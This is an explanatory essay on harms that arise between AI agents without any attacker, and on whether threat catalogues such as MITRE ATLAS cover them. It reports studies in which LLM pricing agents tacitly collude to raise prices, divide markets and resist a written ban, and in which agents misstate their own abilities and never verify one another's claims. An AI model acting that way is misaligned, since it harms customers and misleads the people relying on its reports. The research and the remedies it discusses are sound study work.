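# Multi-agent harms without an attacker in AI security threat databases

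## Threat databases and harms that have no attacker

A threat database is a public catalogue of ways to attack computer systems, usually with matching defences. Security teams use these catalogues every day, and since 2020 some have covered attacks on artificial intelligence. Their entries start from an attacker who has a goal and acts to achieve it. But AI agents, programs that choose and take actions on someone's behalf, can also cause harm when nobody attacks anything. For example, two shops' pricing programs may settle on high prices that the owners never discussed, or two delivery robots may block each other in a corridor while each follows its instructions exactly. Such harms are hard to look up in a threat database, and it isn't obvious whether they belong in one.

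### What defenders use the databases for

One of the best-known threat databases is ATT&CK, which belongs to MITRE, a non-profit American research organisation. It grew out of an exercise on a live, closely monitored part of MITRE's corporate network that had been opened to researchers, where one team imitated known intruders while another tried to catch them. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) explain in *MITRE ATT&CK* that the first team needed a list of things real intruders do to write its scenarios, and the second needed the same list to score itself. MITRE built the first version in September 2013 and published it in May 2015, with 96 techniques grouped under 9 tactics.

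Threat databases are useful mainly because they give each attack a shared name. If one company reports that intruders "stole passwords from memory" and another that they "dumped LSASS", a reader may not notice that both suffered the same attack. Once the attack has one name and one number, analysts can compare the reports and see which groups of intruders favour it. A company can also run the listed attacks against its own network and spend money on detecting the ones that don't set off an alarm. Before buying a security product, it can check rival products against the same list. Strom and colleagues warn against treating ATT&CK as a checklist, since it documents known behaviour and no organisation can realistically cover all of it.

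An ordinary intrusion illustrates the vocabulary. Suppose an intruder has taken over an office computer through a malicious attachment and needs other people's passwords to reach the company's file servers. Getting those passwords is the *tactic*, the attacker's goal at one stage of an attack. The *technique* is the method the attacker uses to reach that goal. Here the intruder runs a program that reads login details from the memory of the Windows process that handles sign-ins, a technique ATT&CK calls OS Credential Dumping. A *mitigation* prevents or weakens the technique. The company could, for instance, withhold from ordinary staff the administrator rights that the program needs. A *weakness* is a flaw in the system that can lead to harm, whether or not anyone exploits it. In this example, Windows keeps reusable login details where a privileged program can read them. MITRE lists weaknesses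 in a separate catalogue, CWE.

Without an intruder, only the weakness remains. Strom and colleagues define even a mitigation in terms of an adversary, as something that stops a technique from working for one. One of their examples is `ipconfig`, a Windows command that displays the computer's network settings. An administrator whose connection has dropped might type it, but ATT&CK includes it only because intruders also type it to find out where they have landed. Strom and colleagues say that sounding an alarm every time would be excessive where staff use the command often and legitimately.

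In autumn 2020, MITRE, Microsoft and other organisations applied the same approach to AI in the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. The matrix followed the structure of ATT&CK so that security analysts would not have to learn a new framework, according to Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020). The partners renamed it ATLAS when they released the second version in spring 2021 (Eidson, *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft*).

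ATLAS now covers agents as well. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from a project that MITRE runs with banks, software companies and other members. They mention that agents acting with less human oversight bring new risks to an organisation, but they explain the expansion in terms of the opportunities such agents give adversaries.

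### Threats and hazards

In everyday speech a threat is often someone who means harm, but the official definitions are broader. The *threat* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects definitions from many standards, most of which begin with "any circumstance or event" that could damage an organisation through its information systems. NIST's *threat event* is broader still and covers any event or situation that could have undesirable consequences, such as a flood in a server room. Security vocabulary has therefore always had room for harm without an attacker. ATT&CK and ATLAS catalogue adversaries by design, so the everyday sense of "threat" describes them better than the official one does.

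Safety engineers start from the word *hazard*. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, a manual for finding the causes of accidents before they happen, define a hazard as a state of a system that will lead to a loss if conditions around it are bad enough. The loss can be of anything the people concerned value, such as a life, a reputation or a space mission. Two aircraft that fly closer together than the minimum separation are in a hazardous state, even if they pass each other safely. So is a chemical plant that leaks toxic gas while the wind is carrying it away from the town. Leveson and Thomas say that engineers must describe the hazard without reference to its cause, which for the aircraft could be a hijacker or a badly written requirement.

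Their handbook describes a case in which nobody meant any harm and every part worked as designed. In Washington state, where car ferries connect the coastal islands to the mainland, a local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When drivers switched off their engines on the ferries, the devices detected the ferries' movement and disabled the cars. The rental cars would not start when the ferries docked, and the ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks had arrived to clear the decks.

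### Taking the attacker away

A harm needs an attacker if it could not occur once every malicious person and malicious input were removed and everything else stayed the same. In the earlier password example, removing the intruder leaves a computer with a weakness, but no passwords are stolen. The harm in the ferry example could still occur, because no attacker was involved.

The rental company did buy the devices because people steal cars, and if no one had ever stolen a car, the ferries would have run on time. But the test has to remove malice from the events themselves but not from their history. Otherwise, almost any accident involving a lock, a password or a spam filter would count as the work of criminals.

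An attacker-free harm is one in which no person or agent intended the damage or supplied a malicious input. Many harms caused by greed fit this definition. For example, a shopkeeper who tells a pricing program to earn as much as possible wants money and does not intend to hurt anyone, so this is not an attack, although customers may be harmed by higher prices.

### How groups of agents fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) classifies the harms that arise between agents, leaving out any risk that a single AI system would pose in essentially the same way. It identifies three failure modes, distinguished by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

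- Miscoordination: agents with the same goal fail to act compatibly, as when every driver wants to avoid a crash but some keep left and others keep right.
- Conflict: agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and at least one of them could have done better at no cost to the others.
- Collusion: agents cooperate where people need them to compete, for example by keeping prices high at the customers' expense.

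"Conflict" is broader here than in ordinary English. It includes wars and lawsuits, but also the overuse of a shared fishing ground by people who have no hostility toward one another. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, where the agents' own goals are at odds with the outcome people want, so more capable agents may make things worse.

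The failure modes describe what went wrong between the agents. Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors, the mechanisms that cause these failures. These factors operate largely independently of the agents' goals.

- Information asymmetries: some agents know things that others don't, so they misjudge or mislead one another.
- Network effects: a small change in a few agents, or in who is connected to whom, changes the behaviour of the whole group.
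- Selection pressures: training and market choice favour agents with undesirable habits.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that keep adapting to one another set off feedback loops that nobody can predict.
- Commitment and trust: agents cannot make believable promises and miss out on deals that would help everyone, or they bind themselves too rigidly.
- Emergent agency: a group of harmless systems acquires abilities or goals that none of its members has.
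- Multi-agent security: having many agents creates new ways to attack and new things to attack.

The list is open-ended, and its factors overlap. A conflict may begin because one agent lacks information, escalate through a feedback loop and then continue because neither side can trust the other. The factors also differ in how much evidence supports them. Hammond and colleagues give a case study for every factor except emergent agency, and they call their discussion of it speculative.

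Security is the only one of the seven factors that presupposes an adversary. The other six can cause harm even when every operator is honest, but they can also involve an attacker. Hammond and colleagues place deception under information asymmetries and extortion under commitment and trust. Under network effects, they describe errors that spread from agent to agent by accident, and add that a malicious agent could plant an error that spreads the same way. An attack can also lead to any of the failure modes. Knowing that a harm was a case of conflict, or that it spread through a network, therefore doesn't establish whether anyone attacked, so the test has to be applied to each case.

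The "one in seven" figure also doesn't measure security's share of the harm. Nobody has shown that the factors cause equal amounts of harm, and security might account for most of it or very little. The taxonomy does establish several well-described routes to harm that involve no adversary, so a defender who looks only for adversaries would miss them.

Hammond and colleagues distinguish in a footnote between security, which aims to prevent harm *to* a given entity, and safety, which aims to prevent harm *from* it. This distinction helps explain which harms the databases cover. ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems, so the AI system is the victim. When pricing programs collude, the customers are the victims and the programs are unharmed.

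### Benign for whom?

An agent is called benign if nobody has compromised it and it pursues the goal its operator gave it. The term doesn't cover the agent's effects on anyone else. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town, so that its user can decide later where to eat and cancel the rest. This serves the user very well but leaves fewer tables for other diners.

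If a second user has a similar assistant on the same evening, each assistant books whatever tables it can get and finds half the town's restaurants fully booked, so both users may miss out on the restaurant they would have chosen. Both agents are benign, but each has harmed the other's user and the restaurants, which are left with empty tables. An investigator looking for a faulty or hijacked agent would find two that had acted faithfully for their users, though the flood of bookings might look very much like an attack to a restaurant owner.

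Better aligning AI systems with the wishes of the people they work for would not remove the problem. Hammond and colleagues argue that even capable, aligned agents with very similar goals can together cause disastrous outcomes. They also argue that a system can work as intended when examined alone and still contribute to serious harm in a wider network. Testing each agent separately, however thoroughly, could miss both kinds of harm.

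ATT&CK and ATLAS do what they were designed to do, which is describe adversaries. But companies use these catalogues to decide what to test and where to spend, and they can easily overlook a harm that has no entry. So it matters which parts of a threat record someone could fill in when there was no attacker.

The restaurant bookings are a first test case. The weakness and mitigations are easy to identify. The booking systems let one customer hold a table everywhere at once, and a deposit or a limit on simultaneous reservations could reduce the problem. The technique is harder to identify, because the mass booking can be described step by step but nobody used it as a means of attack. The tactic is harder still, because it should be the attacker's goal and the two users only wanted dinner, yet ATT&CK requires a tactic for every technique.

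## How agents that work as designed can fail together

The two restaurant assistants served users who were competing for the same tables, but agents can also fail together when they have nothing to compete for.

### Left or right

Suppose two delivery robots are driving towards each other along a corridor. They pass safely if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right. If one keeps left and the other keeps right, they block each other and neither parcel arrives. In the table below, a robot scores 1 for a delivery and 0 for a blockage, with robot A's score first.

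| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two scores in each cell are the same, so every outcome is as good for A as it is for B. Failure here is pure miscoordination, which can happen because the game has two perfect solutions and nothing in the table favours either.

Suppose one manufacturer trains robot A among robots that keep left, and another trains robot B among robots that keep right. Each robot passes every test in its own factory. If each manufacturer independently picks a side with equal probability, half of all pairs from different manufacturers will get stuck on average. If a share *p* of robots keep left, two robots drawn at random get stuck with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 18% when nine in ten keep left. A right-keeping robot would then get stuck with nine of every ten robots it met,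 and a left-keeping robot with only one in ten, although both are equally well built.

Neither robot is broken, but A and B are incompatible with each other. Replacing either one with a copy of the other ends the blockage.

A robot that stays stuck is arguably badly designed, because it could back off and choose a side at random. Each attempt would give it an even chance of getting past, so only about 3% of blocked pairs would still be stuck after five attempts. Either manufacturer could add this rule without consulting the other, so a mitigation exists even though neither robot broke its specification. However, the rule only helps when there is time for several attempts.

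Agents that share a goal could coordinate more quickly by communicating. Hammond and colleagues point out that one agent can announce what it will do and the others can follow, since none gains by lying. They expect problems to remain where agents must make split-second decisions or where communication takes too many resources. They also explain why developers can't prepare an agent for this game in isolation. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player has a strategy that guarantees a certain result whatever the opponent does. The corridor game has no such strategy, because the right move depends on a partner the developer may never have seen. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026), a review of 40 safety tests, likewise holds that tests of single agents cannot predict the risks that arise between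 agents.

Hammond and colleagues staged a similar clash between language models on a simulated two-lane road. They further trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. Drivers pull over to the right for emergency vehicles in the United States and to the left in India. In each simulation, an ambulance approached from behind. A third model, GPT-4 Vision, described the scene in words, and each driving model chose an action such as changing lanes or holding its speed. A run counted as a failure if conflicting moves blocked the ambulance.

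The specialised pair failed in 31 of 40 runs (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 for pairs of GPT-3.5 models without the extra training. Some failures were to be expected because the researchers had picked two rules that contradict each other, but training each model to follow its local rules made the pair much worse at sharing a road. Testing two American-trained models together would have shown how much of the increase in failures came from the mismatch and how much from the extra training itself. The simulation had no real sensors or continuous steering, as Hammond and colleagues acknowledge, so its failure rate does not indicate how often such models would fail in real traffic.

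### The Amazon outage of October 2025

The robots and the driving models had never interacted with their partners before. In October 2025, programs that one company had built to work together clashed. These programs followed fixed rules and were not AI agents, but they acted without waiting for a human and shared a goal.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and storage. Many of its services depend on DynamoDB, an AWS database. Programs reach it by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns the numerical addresses of machines that can answer. DynamoDB needs hundreds of thousands of DNS entries, and they change as machines fail or join, so AWS had automated the updates.

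According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the work was divided between two kinds of program. A Planner watched the machines and regularly wrote a new plan for which of them should receive traffic. Enactors copied the plans into the address book. Three Enactors ran independently in separate locations, for resilience. On the night of 19 October, two of them interfered with each other in the Northern Virginia region:

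1. One Enactor took up a plan, checked that it was newer than the plan in force, and began to apply it to one address entry after another.
2. It ran into unusually long delays and had to keep retrying. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans.
3. Another Enactor took up one of those newer plans and quickly applied it to every entry.
4. The fast Enactor then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
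5. At the same moment, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main entry for the region and overwrote the new plan there with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and by now the result of that check was out of date.
6. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the plan in force. All the addresses in the main entry disappeared.

The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented every Enactor from applying further plans, so the automation could not repair the error. From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, programs that looked up DynamoDB in that region got no address to connect to. Engineers traced the problem to DNS by 12:38 a.m. and restored the entries by 2:25 a.m. Other services took until that afternoon to recover. Some callers to companies that use Amazon's call-centre software heard busy tones or silence. InfoQ (2025), a software news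 site, reports that the outage affected most services in AWS's most popular region.

AWS calls the cause a "latent race condition", a flaw that shows only when events happen in an unlucky order. So the design did have a flaw, but each program followed its rules. Checking the age of a plan before applying it is sensible, and so is deleting old plans. The failure was possible only because there was more than one Enactor, so a faster one could overtake a slower one and delete its plan. AWS had added the extra Enactors to make the system more reliable.

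The outage also caused harm without an attacker. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide. It said it wouldn't turn them back on until it had fixed the race condition and added protections against applying wrong plans.

### Loops that feed themselves

Restoring the address entries did not end the outage, because the interruption had set off a different kind of failure. A physical server at AWS needs a current registration, called a lease, with a management program before it can take on new virtual machines. The program could not keep the leases current without DynamoDB. When the database came back, the program tried to renew leases across the whole region, but there were so many that attempts expired before they finished. Each expired attempt added a new one to the queue, and the program stopped making progress. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart some of the program's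 machines to clear the queues.

This is a feedback loop, in which a system's output returns as its input. Whether a change fades or keeps growing depends on the loop's *gain*, the factor by which the change is multiplied each round. With a gain of 0.5, a change of 100 shrinks to 50, then 25. With a gain of 1.5, it grows to 150, then 225, and passes 5,000 on the tenth round.

Two booksellers on Amazon's website created such a loop in 2011. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how a colleague of Eisen's, looking for the out-of-print biology book *The Making of a Fly*, found used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. Both sellers of new copies were using pricing programs. The Scholarly Kitchen (2011), a publishing blog, reports that one seller, profnath, set its price at 99.83% of bordeebook's, while bordeebook set its price at 127% of profnath's.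 Each full round therefore multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.27, or about 1.268.

Suppose bordeebook had started at $100. Profnath's program would have set its price at $99.83, and bordeebook's would then have raised its own to $126.78. Bordeebook's price would have been $160.74 after two rounds, about $1,073 after ten and about $22.9 million after 52. Its real price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April 2011, before profnath noticed and lowered its own price.

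Neither rule is absurd on its own. Undercutting a rival by a fraction of a per cent is ordinary competition, and charging more could make sense for a seller that had no copy and would need to buy the rival's to fill an order. Either program would have settled on a price at once if its competitor's price had been fixed. But a price cap in either program would also have stopped the climb, just as either robot would usually clear the corridor by changing sides at random.

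Financial markets have similar loops, with far more money involved. A program that sells when prices fall pushes them lower, which triggers selling by other programs. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Hammond and colleagues report that trading volume was almost eight times that of the same period the day before. They add that, according to later studies, high-speed trading programs contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market, but did not cause it.

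The Flash Crash is better evidence of how little time people have to intervene than of harm without an attacker. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty in 2016 to manipulating the market with orders he meant to cancel, and people still dispute how much he contributed to the crash. Competition rewards trading programs that act much faster than their supervisors, so Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require automatic pauses when a system's behaviour crosses a set threshold.

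### Teams of language-model agents

No public account of a clash between deployed language-model agents seems to be as detailed as Amazon's. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) mentions a catalogue of 63 failures of agents in real use, including runaway loops and endless retries, but a single agent can also get caught in a loop. Most of the detailed evidence comes from experiments whose organisers recorded every message.

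*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known collection of these failures. It uses traces, the complete logs of what agents wrote and did, from seven popular systems in which several language-model agents divide up a task. In ChatDev, for example, the agents play the staff of a small software company. Six experts took part in the analysis. They read the traces, described what had gone wrong, and developed categories from those descriptions, revising them until they covered what the experts saw. Annotators who labelled the same traces separately then reached an agreement of 0.88, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A language model given the definitions and examples labelled the larger collection of 1,642 traces.

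The resulting taxonomy, MAST, groups 14 kinds of failure into three classes. Each share below is a proportion of all the failures found, and one run can contain several failures.

| Class | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | about 44% | An agent repeats finished steps, ignores part of the task or doesn't recognise when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | about 32% | An agent ignores a colleague's input, withholds information or fails to ask when something is unclear |
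| Checking the result | about 24% | The team stops too early, or checks its work incompletely or wrongly |

An earlier version of the study, based on fewer traces, put the shares at 42%, 37% and 21%, and *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* still quotes those figures.

The shares depend on labels that come largely from a language model, and such labels can miss many failures. *MASIF* (2026) combined 1,048 of the MAST traces with 780 new ones and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to search them for what it calls implicit failures. Two people then checked a sample of 45 traces and found 21 failures that the model had missed. Only five of the 21 were on both people's lists, so even careful readers disagree about what counts as a failure in a long conversation between agents.

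MAST also measures unfinished or badly done tasks, such as a program that doesn't run. Few of these failures would be harmful in the ordinary sense, but they are useful evidence of what goes wrong between agents, because the same misunderstanding could do real damage if the agents were managing a power grid or a hospital's drug orders.

### Bad teamwork or weak models?

A team of agents can fail because its members work badly together or because one of them is not good enough. If the problem is a weak model, a better one may remove it, and there is little need for a database of harms that arise between agents. The MAST shares don't show which it is, because even the class for misalignment between agents includes failures of a single agent. The largest entry in that class, at about 13% of all failures, covers agents whose actions don't match their own stated reasoning, which can also happen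 when an agent works alone. Without that entry, the class falls from 32% to about 19% of all failures. Some failures in the other classes may come from the interaction between agents, for instance when one agent approves another's faulty work.

Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone will not be enough to prevent these failures. They improved some teams' results by changing the agents' roles and procedures while keeping the same model. This is good evidence that a team's organisation matters, but weaker evidence that the failures would persist with a better model, because a more capable agent might cope with a badly organised team.

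*CooperBench* (2026) compared pairs of coding agents with single agents more directly. Each agent in a pair built one feature of the same software, where their changes could conflict, while a single agent built both features. With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs succeeded in only 25% of cases, around 50% lower than the success rate of a single agent. Weak programming can't explain the gap, because the same model could often build both features alone. Both models date from 2025, and the gap may be smaller with newer ones.

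Training can reduce some failures of interaction between agents. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) reports that small models had fewer MAST failures of some kinds after they were trained to share and use information. Failures of specification and system design hardly changed. They appeared in about 88% of conversations both before and after training, a difference of 0.1 percentage points.

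Discussion between agents can make them abandon a correct answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a team of agents that criticised one another's views before settling on a probability estimate. The pressure to agree led the team to drop a correct minority view. The dissenting agent already had the better answer, so this failure could not have happened if it had worked alone. In another case, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones committed to a confident estimate without checking that the evidence passed to them had any substance.

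More recent models still have trouble working together when they represent different people or companies. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 2,500 runs with models that included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent had its own files, tools and instructions, and could reach the others only by sending messages. The 488 scenarios ranged from legal work, where the agents shared a goal, to contract negotiations, where their interests conflicted.

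In one legal task, the lead agent said it had not reviewed an expert's report because nobody had provided it. Another agent had the report, but the lead agent had never contacted that agent. The file and the message system both worked, and the two agents served the same purpose. Across the runs, a list of available colleagues was often not enough to get an agent to contact one. Whether it did depended mainly on whether its instructions said that the colleague had something it needed.

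Shekkizhar and colleagues also found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. One agent said it couldn't access the web because its browser was switched off, although it could have fetched pages another way. If the other agents accept such a statement, none of them tries again. A better model might not make that mistake, but any agent will sometimes be wrong, and a team that never checks can't correct the error. Better models might also learn to check, but Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that for now the rules of the exchange have to require it.

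Some negotiations failed in a different way. In 73 of 175 valid agreements, the two sides signed matching contracts even though a different contract would have made at least one of them better off without making the other worse off. This is conflict in Hammond and colleagues' broad sense, but someone who saw only the signed contracts would have no reason to suspect it.

These runs do not measure how often such failures occur in practice. Shekkizhar and colleagues relied on automated labelling, which people partly checked, and they draw conclusions only about which failures occur. Some scenarios included instructions for an agent to cover up evidence or prompts for agents to collude. Those runs are not attacker-free because they contain deliberate deception or a harmful instruction, but the missing report and the poor contracts can occur without either.

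Whether a failure comes from one weak agent or a bad combination of agents also affects how investigators record it. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) collected 220 failed runs and labelled each with one responsible agent and one decisive step. Such labels help a developer find what to repair, and they suit a case in which one agent misread a file. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats attribution as ambiguous and allows for more than one expert view of where a run went wrong. If the report form allowed only one culprit, an investigator of the robots in the corridor would have to choose between two machines that had both passed their tests.

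## How agents come to coordinate when nobody told them to

Agents can do harm by coordinating successfully. Their operators may notice nothing wrong because the harm falls on other people, whereas two robots stuck in a corridor have obviously failed. Pricing programs are the most studied case of harmful coordination.

### Why a price cut may not pay

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used a simple simulated market that later studies have copied. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. In every round they set their prices at the same moment, and each customer buys from one seller or from neither. With 100 potential customers, seller 1 sells 100 × *A*₁ / (*A*₁ + *A*₂ + 1) units, where *A* = e^(8 − 4 × price) measures how attractive a seller's offer is and the 1 stands for buying nothing. The formula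 gives these profits per round:

| | Seller 1 | Seller 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.473 | 22.29 | 22.29 |
| Both charge 1.925 | 33.75 | 33.75 |
| Seller 1 charges 1.66, seller 2 charges 1.925 | 41.17 | 19.99 |

The competitive price is 1.473, at which neither seller could earn more by changing only its own price. A monopolist that owned both products would charge 1.925. If both sellers charge that price, seller 1 can gain 7.42 in one round by cutting its price to 1.66.

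Suppose seller 2 responds by charging the competitive price for one round, seller 1 does the same, and both then return to 1.925. Seller 1 earns 11.46 less in that round than if it had never cut its price. The cut is therefore profitable only if seller 1 values profit in the next round at less than about 65% of profit now; otherwise, it does better to keep the high price. The sellers don't need to exchange messages for this to work, but each has to see the other's prices and react to them.

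### How programs learn to punish

The programs in Calvano and colleagues' study had to discover all this by trial and error. They used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table of estimates. Each entry covers one situation (the prices that both sellers charged recently) and one price that the program could charge next. The entry estimates the total profit that would follow, with later profit counting for less. After each round the program corrects the entry it has just used:

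new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate for the new situation)

Here α sets how fast the program learns and δ sets how much weight it gives to future earnings. Suppose α is 0.1, δ is 0.95, the old estimate is 600, the program has just earned 33.75, and its highest estimate for the new situation is 660. The new estimate is 0.9 × 600 + 0.1 × (33.75 + 0.95 × 660), or about 606.

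Two such programs can reach high prices roughly as follows:

1. Each program tries prices at random, because it knows nothing about the market.
2. Sometimes both happen to charge a high price. Both earn well, so their estimates for staying high go up.
3. One program experiments with a cut and earns more in that round. The other loses customers, and finds that after a cut it does better with a low price of its own.
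4. The first program's estimate for cutting includes what comes next, which is now a spell of low prices. The estimate drops below the one for staying high.
5. Both programs also learn that low prices on both sides pay badly, so they climb back up.

Nothing guarantees this, because each program is learning about a rival that is itself changing, and there is no general theorem that such a pair will settle down. Calvano and colleagues therefore ran the simulation 1,000 times for each set of conditions. The programs typically ended up somewhat below the monopoly price but well above the competitive one. After a price cut, they punished each other for a limited time and then gradually returned to the old level. Collusion decreased with more sellers, though a good deal of it remained with three or four. It also persisted when costs were unequal and when demand changed randomly.

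The punishments matter because high prices alone don't prove collusion. Calvano and colleagues point to an older study by Waltman and Kaymak, whose programs restricted supply even more when they had no memory of past rounds. A program without memory can't punish anyone, so those programs had probably failed to find the best strategy. Customers pay too much either way, but better learning would correct that failure, while it might make collusion more effective.

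### Pricing agents that use language models

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) put language models into the same market. Each seller's agent ran on GPT-4 and was told in everyday language to maximise its user's long-run profit. It received the last 100 rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. It could not contact its rival and was not told that the rival was a program.

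Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, running each 21 times for 300 rounds. The first repeated that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability. The second mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. Agents with the first prompt could still predict how customers would respond to a lower price. When Fish and colleagues asked whether it would sell more, the agents said yes 20 times out of 20.

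To compare such results, economists can use the *profit-gain index*:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit gain index is 0 when sellers earn only the competitive profit (22.29) and 1 when they earn as much as a monopolist (33.75). In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. The average profit was 27.19, so the index was (27.19 − 22.29) / (33.75 − 22.29), or about 0.43.

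The index measures sellers' profit gains, which can be modest even when customers pay high prices, because a seller that charges too much loses sales. The average price in the GPT-5.2 runs was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

The agents' written plans suggest why they kept prices up. Of 88,419 sentences in the GPT-4 agents' plans, only 239 mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were about avoiding one. Fish and colleagues then reset finished runs to an earlier round, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting the rival lowered them by 0.038. These effects are small in a market where the monopolist's mark-up is 0.925, but they show that the plans influenced the prices.

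The evidence that these agents punished each other is weaker than it is for the Q-learning programs. With the first prompt, a fall of 0.10 in one seller's price was followed by an average fall of only about 0.01 in the other's next price. This average comes from ordinary rounds, so the response to a large, deliberate cut could be stronger.

Results also depend on the model. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. The first prompt again led to higher prices, with 76% of runs ending above the competitive level, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the second prompt, the average price was below the competitive level. Garra then tested three remedies. A warning in the prompt reduced overpricing but did not eliminate it. Simulated damages that grew with the overcharge brought prices close to the competitive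 level, and adding a seller with random prices lowered them the most.

### Dividing a market

Sellers can also collude by dividing a market between them. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) put two language-model firms in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises, and gave them two products to make. When each firm could make one of the products more cheaply than its rival, each came to dominate that product in all ten runs, although nobody had suggested it and the firms couldn't communicate.

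Some of this specialisation would happen without collusion, because a firm should concentrate on what it makes cheaply. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) therefore counted only the specialisation and market concentration beyond what competing firms would have reached. It graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe) and compared three sets of rules, with 90 runs for each.

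| Rules | Runs with severe collusion | Average grade |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 3.10 |
| Written ban in the prompt | 44.4% | 3.02 |
| Monitoring with warnings, fines and suspensions | 5.6% | 1.82 |

The written ban made no reliable difference, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it than without it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the fines' success by arguing that the chance of a sanction times its cost must at least equal the extra profit from colluding. If collusion brings in an extra 100 and the chance of a sanction is one in four, the sanction has to cost at least 400.

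The success may partly reflect how it was measured. The monitoring program checked for specialisation and concentration, which also determined the grades, so the agents had a direct reason to avoid those patterns. Total profits also fell, from about 79,800 to 66,800, but the fines account for some of that drop. The finding that the ban failed is more secure, and it is a problem for any company that hopes to prevent collusion with an instruction in a prompt.

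### Would this happen in a real market?

The Q-learning programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning. A shop that changed its prices every hour would need 57 years to complete 500,000 rounds, and few owners would accept random prices in the meantime. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge this problem but add that prices began to rise much earlier. Language models largely avoid it because they are already trained, and they reached high prices within 300 rounds.

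A harder objection is that most experiments pair two nearly identical agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used agents running the language model DeepSeek-R1 and varied one feature at a time. Two patient agents with the same information raised prices 22% above the competitive level. The increase fell to 10% when one agent cared only about immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less access to its competitor's past prices. When a language model faced a Q-learning program, the increase was 2% to 8%. With five sellers, it was 3%.

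Other differences did not protect customers. A large model paired with a smaller one still raised prices by 21%, because the large one led and the small one followed. With three sellers, the increase reached 36%, more than with two. In the Cournot study, pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Fish and colleagues had agents with their two different prompts compete against each other and still found prices above the competitive level. They also told agents to prefer early profit to late profit, which should make collusion harder, but prices hardly changed. So the objection holds for some kinds of difference between agents, and much depends on how many firms end up using the same software and similar instructions.

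Evidence from real markets is scarce. The main example is a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. Keppo and colleagues report that, in this study, pricing software raised stations' margins only where all local competitors had adopted it. One would expect this pattern if the programs had stopped competing with each other. It is hard to explain by better demand prediction alone, which should also have helped a station that was the only one to adopt the software.

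But we can't tell from margins how the programs did it. They may have learned to punish price cuts, or someone may have set them to follow the prices of the station across the road. Firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works. Station owners choose whether to buy it, so places where everyone adopted it may differ in other ways. The study also isn't evidence about language models, which haven't been setting prices long enough to produce much public data.

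### Coordinated or merely alike?

Two petrol stations that raise their prices on the same morning may both be reacting to the price of oil. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) presents tests for distinguishing coordination from behaviour that only resembles it, and applies them to a game unrelated to markets.

In the main experiments, ten agents each proposed a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. After each round the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They didn't know one another's guesses or how many agents were playing. The group needs some agents to adjust while others hold still, so identical agents do badly. For example, if the total is 20 too high and all ten lower their guesses by 5, it becomes 30 too low, and then they all raise them again.

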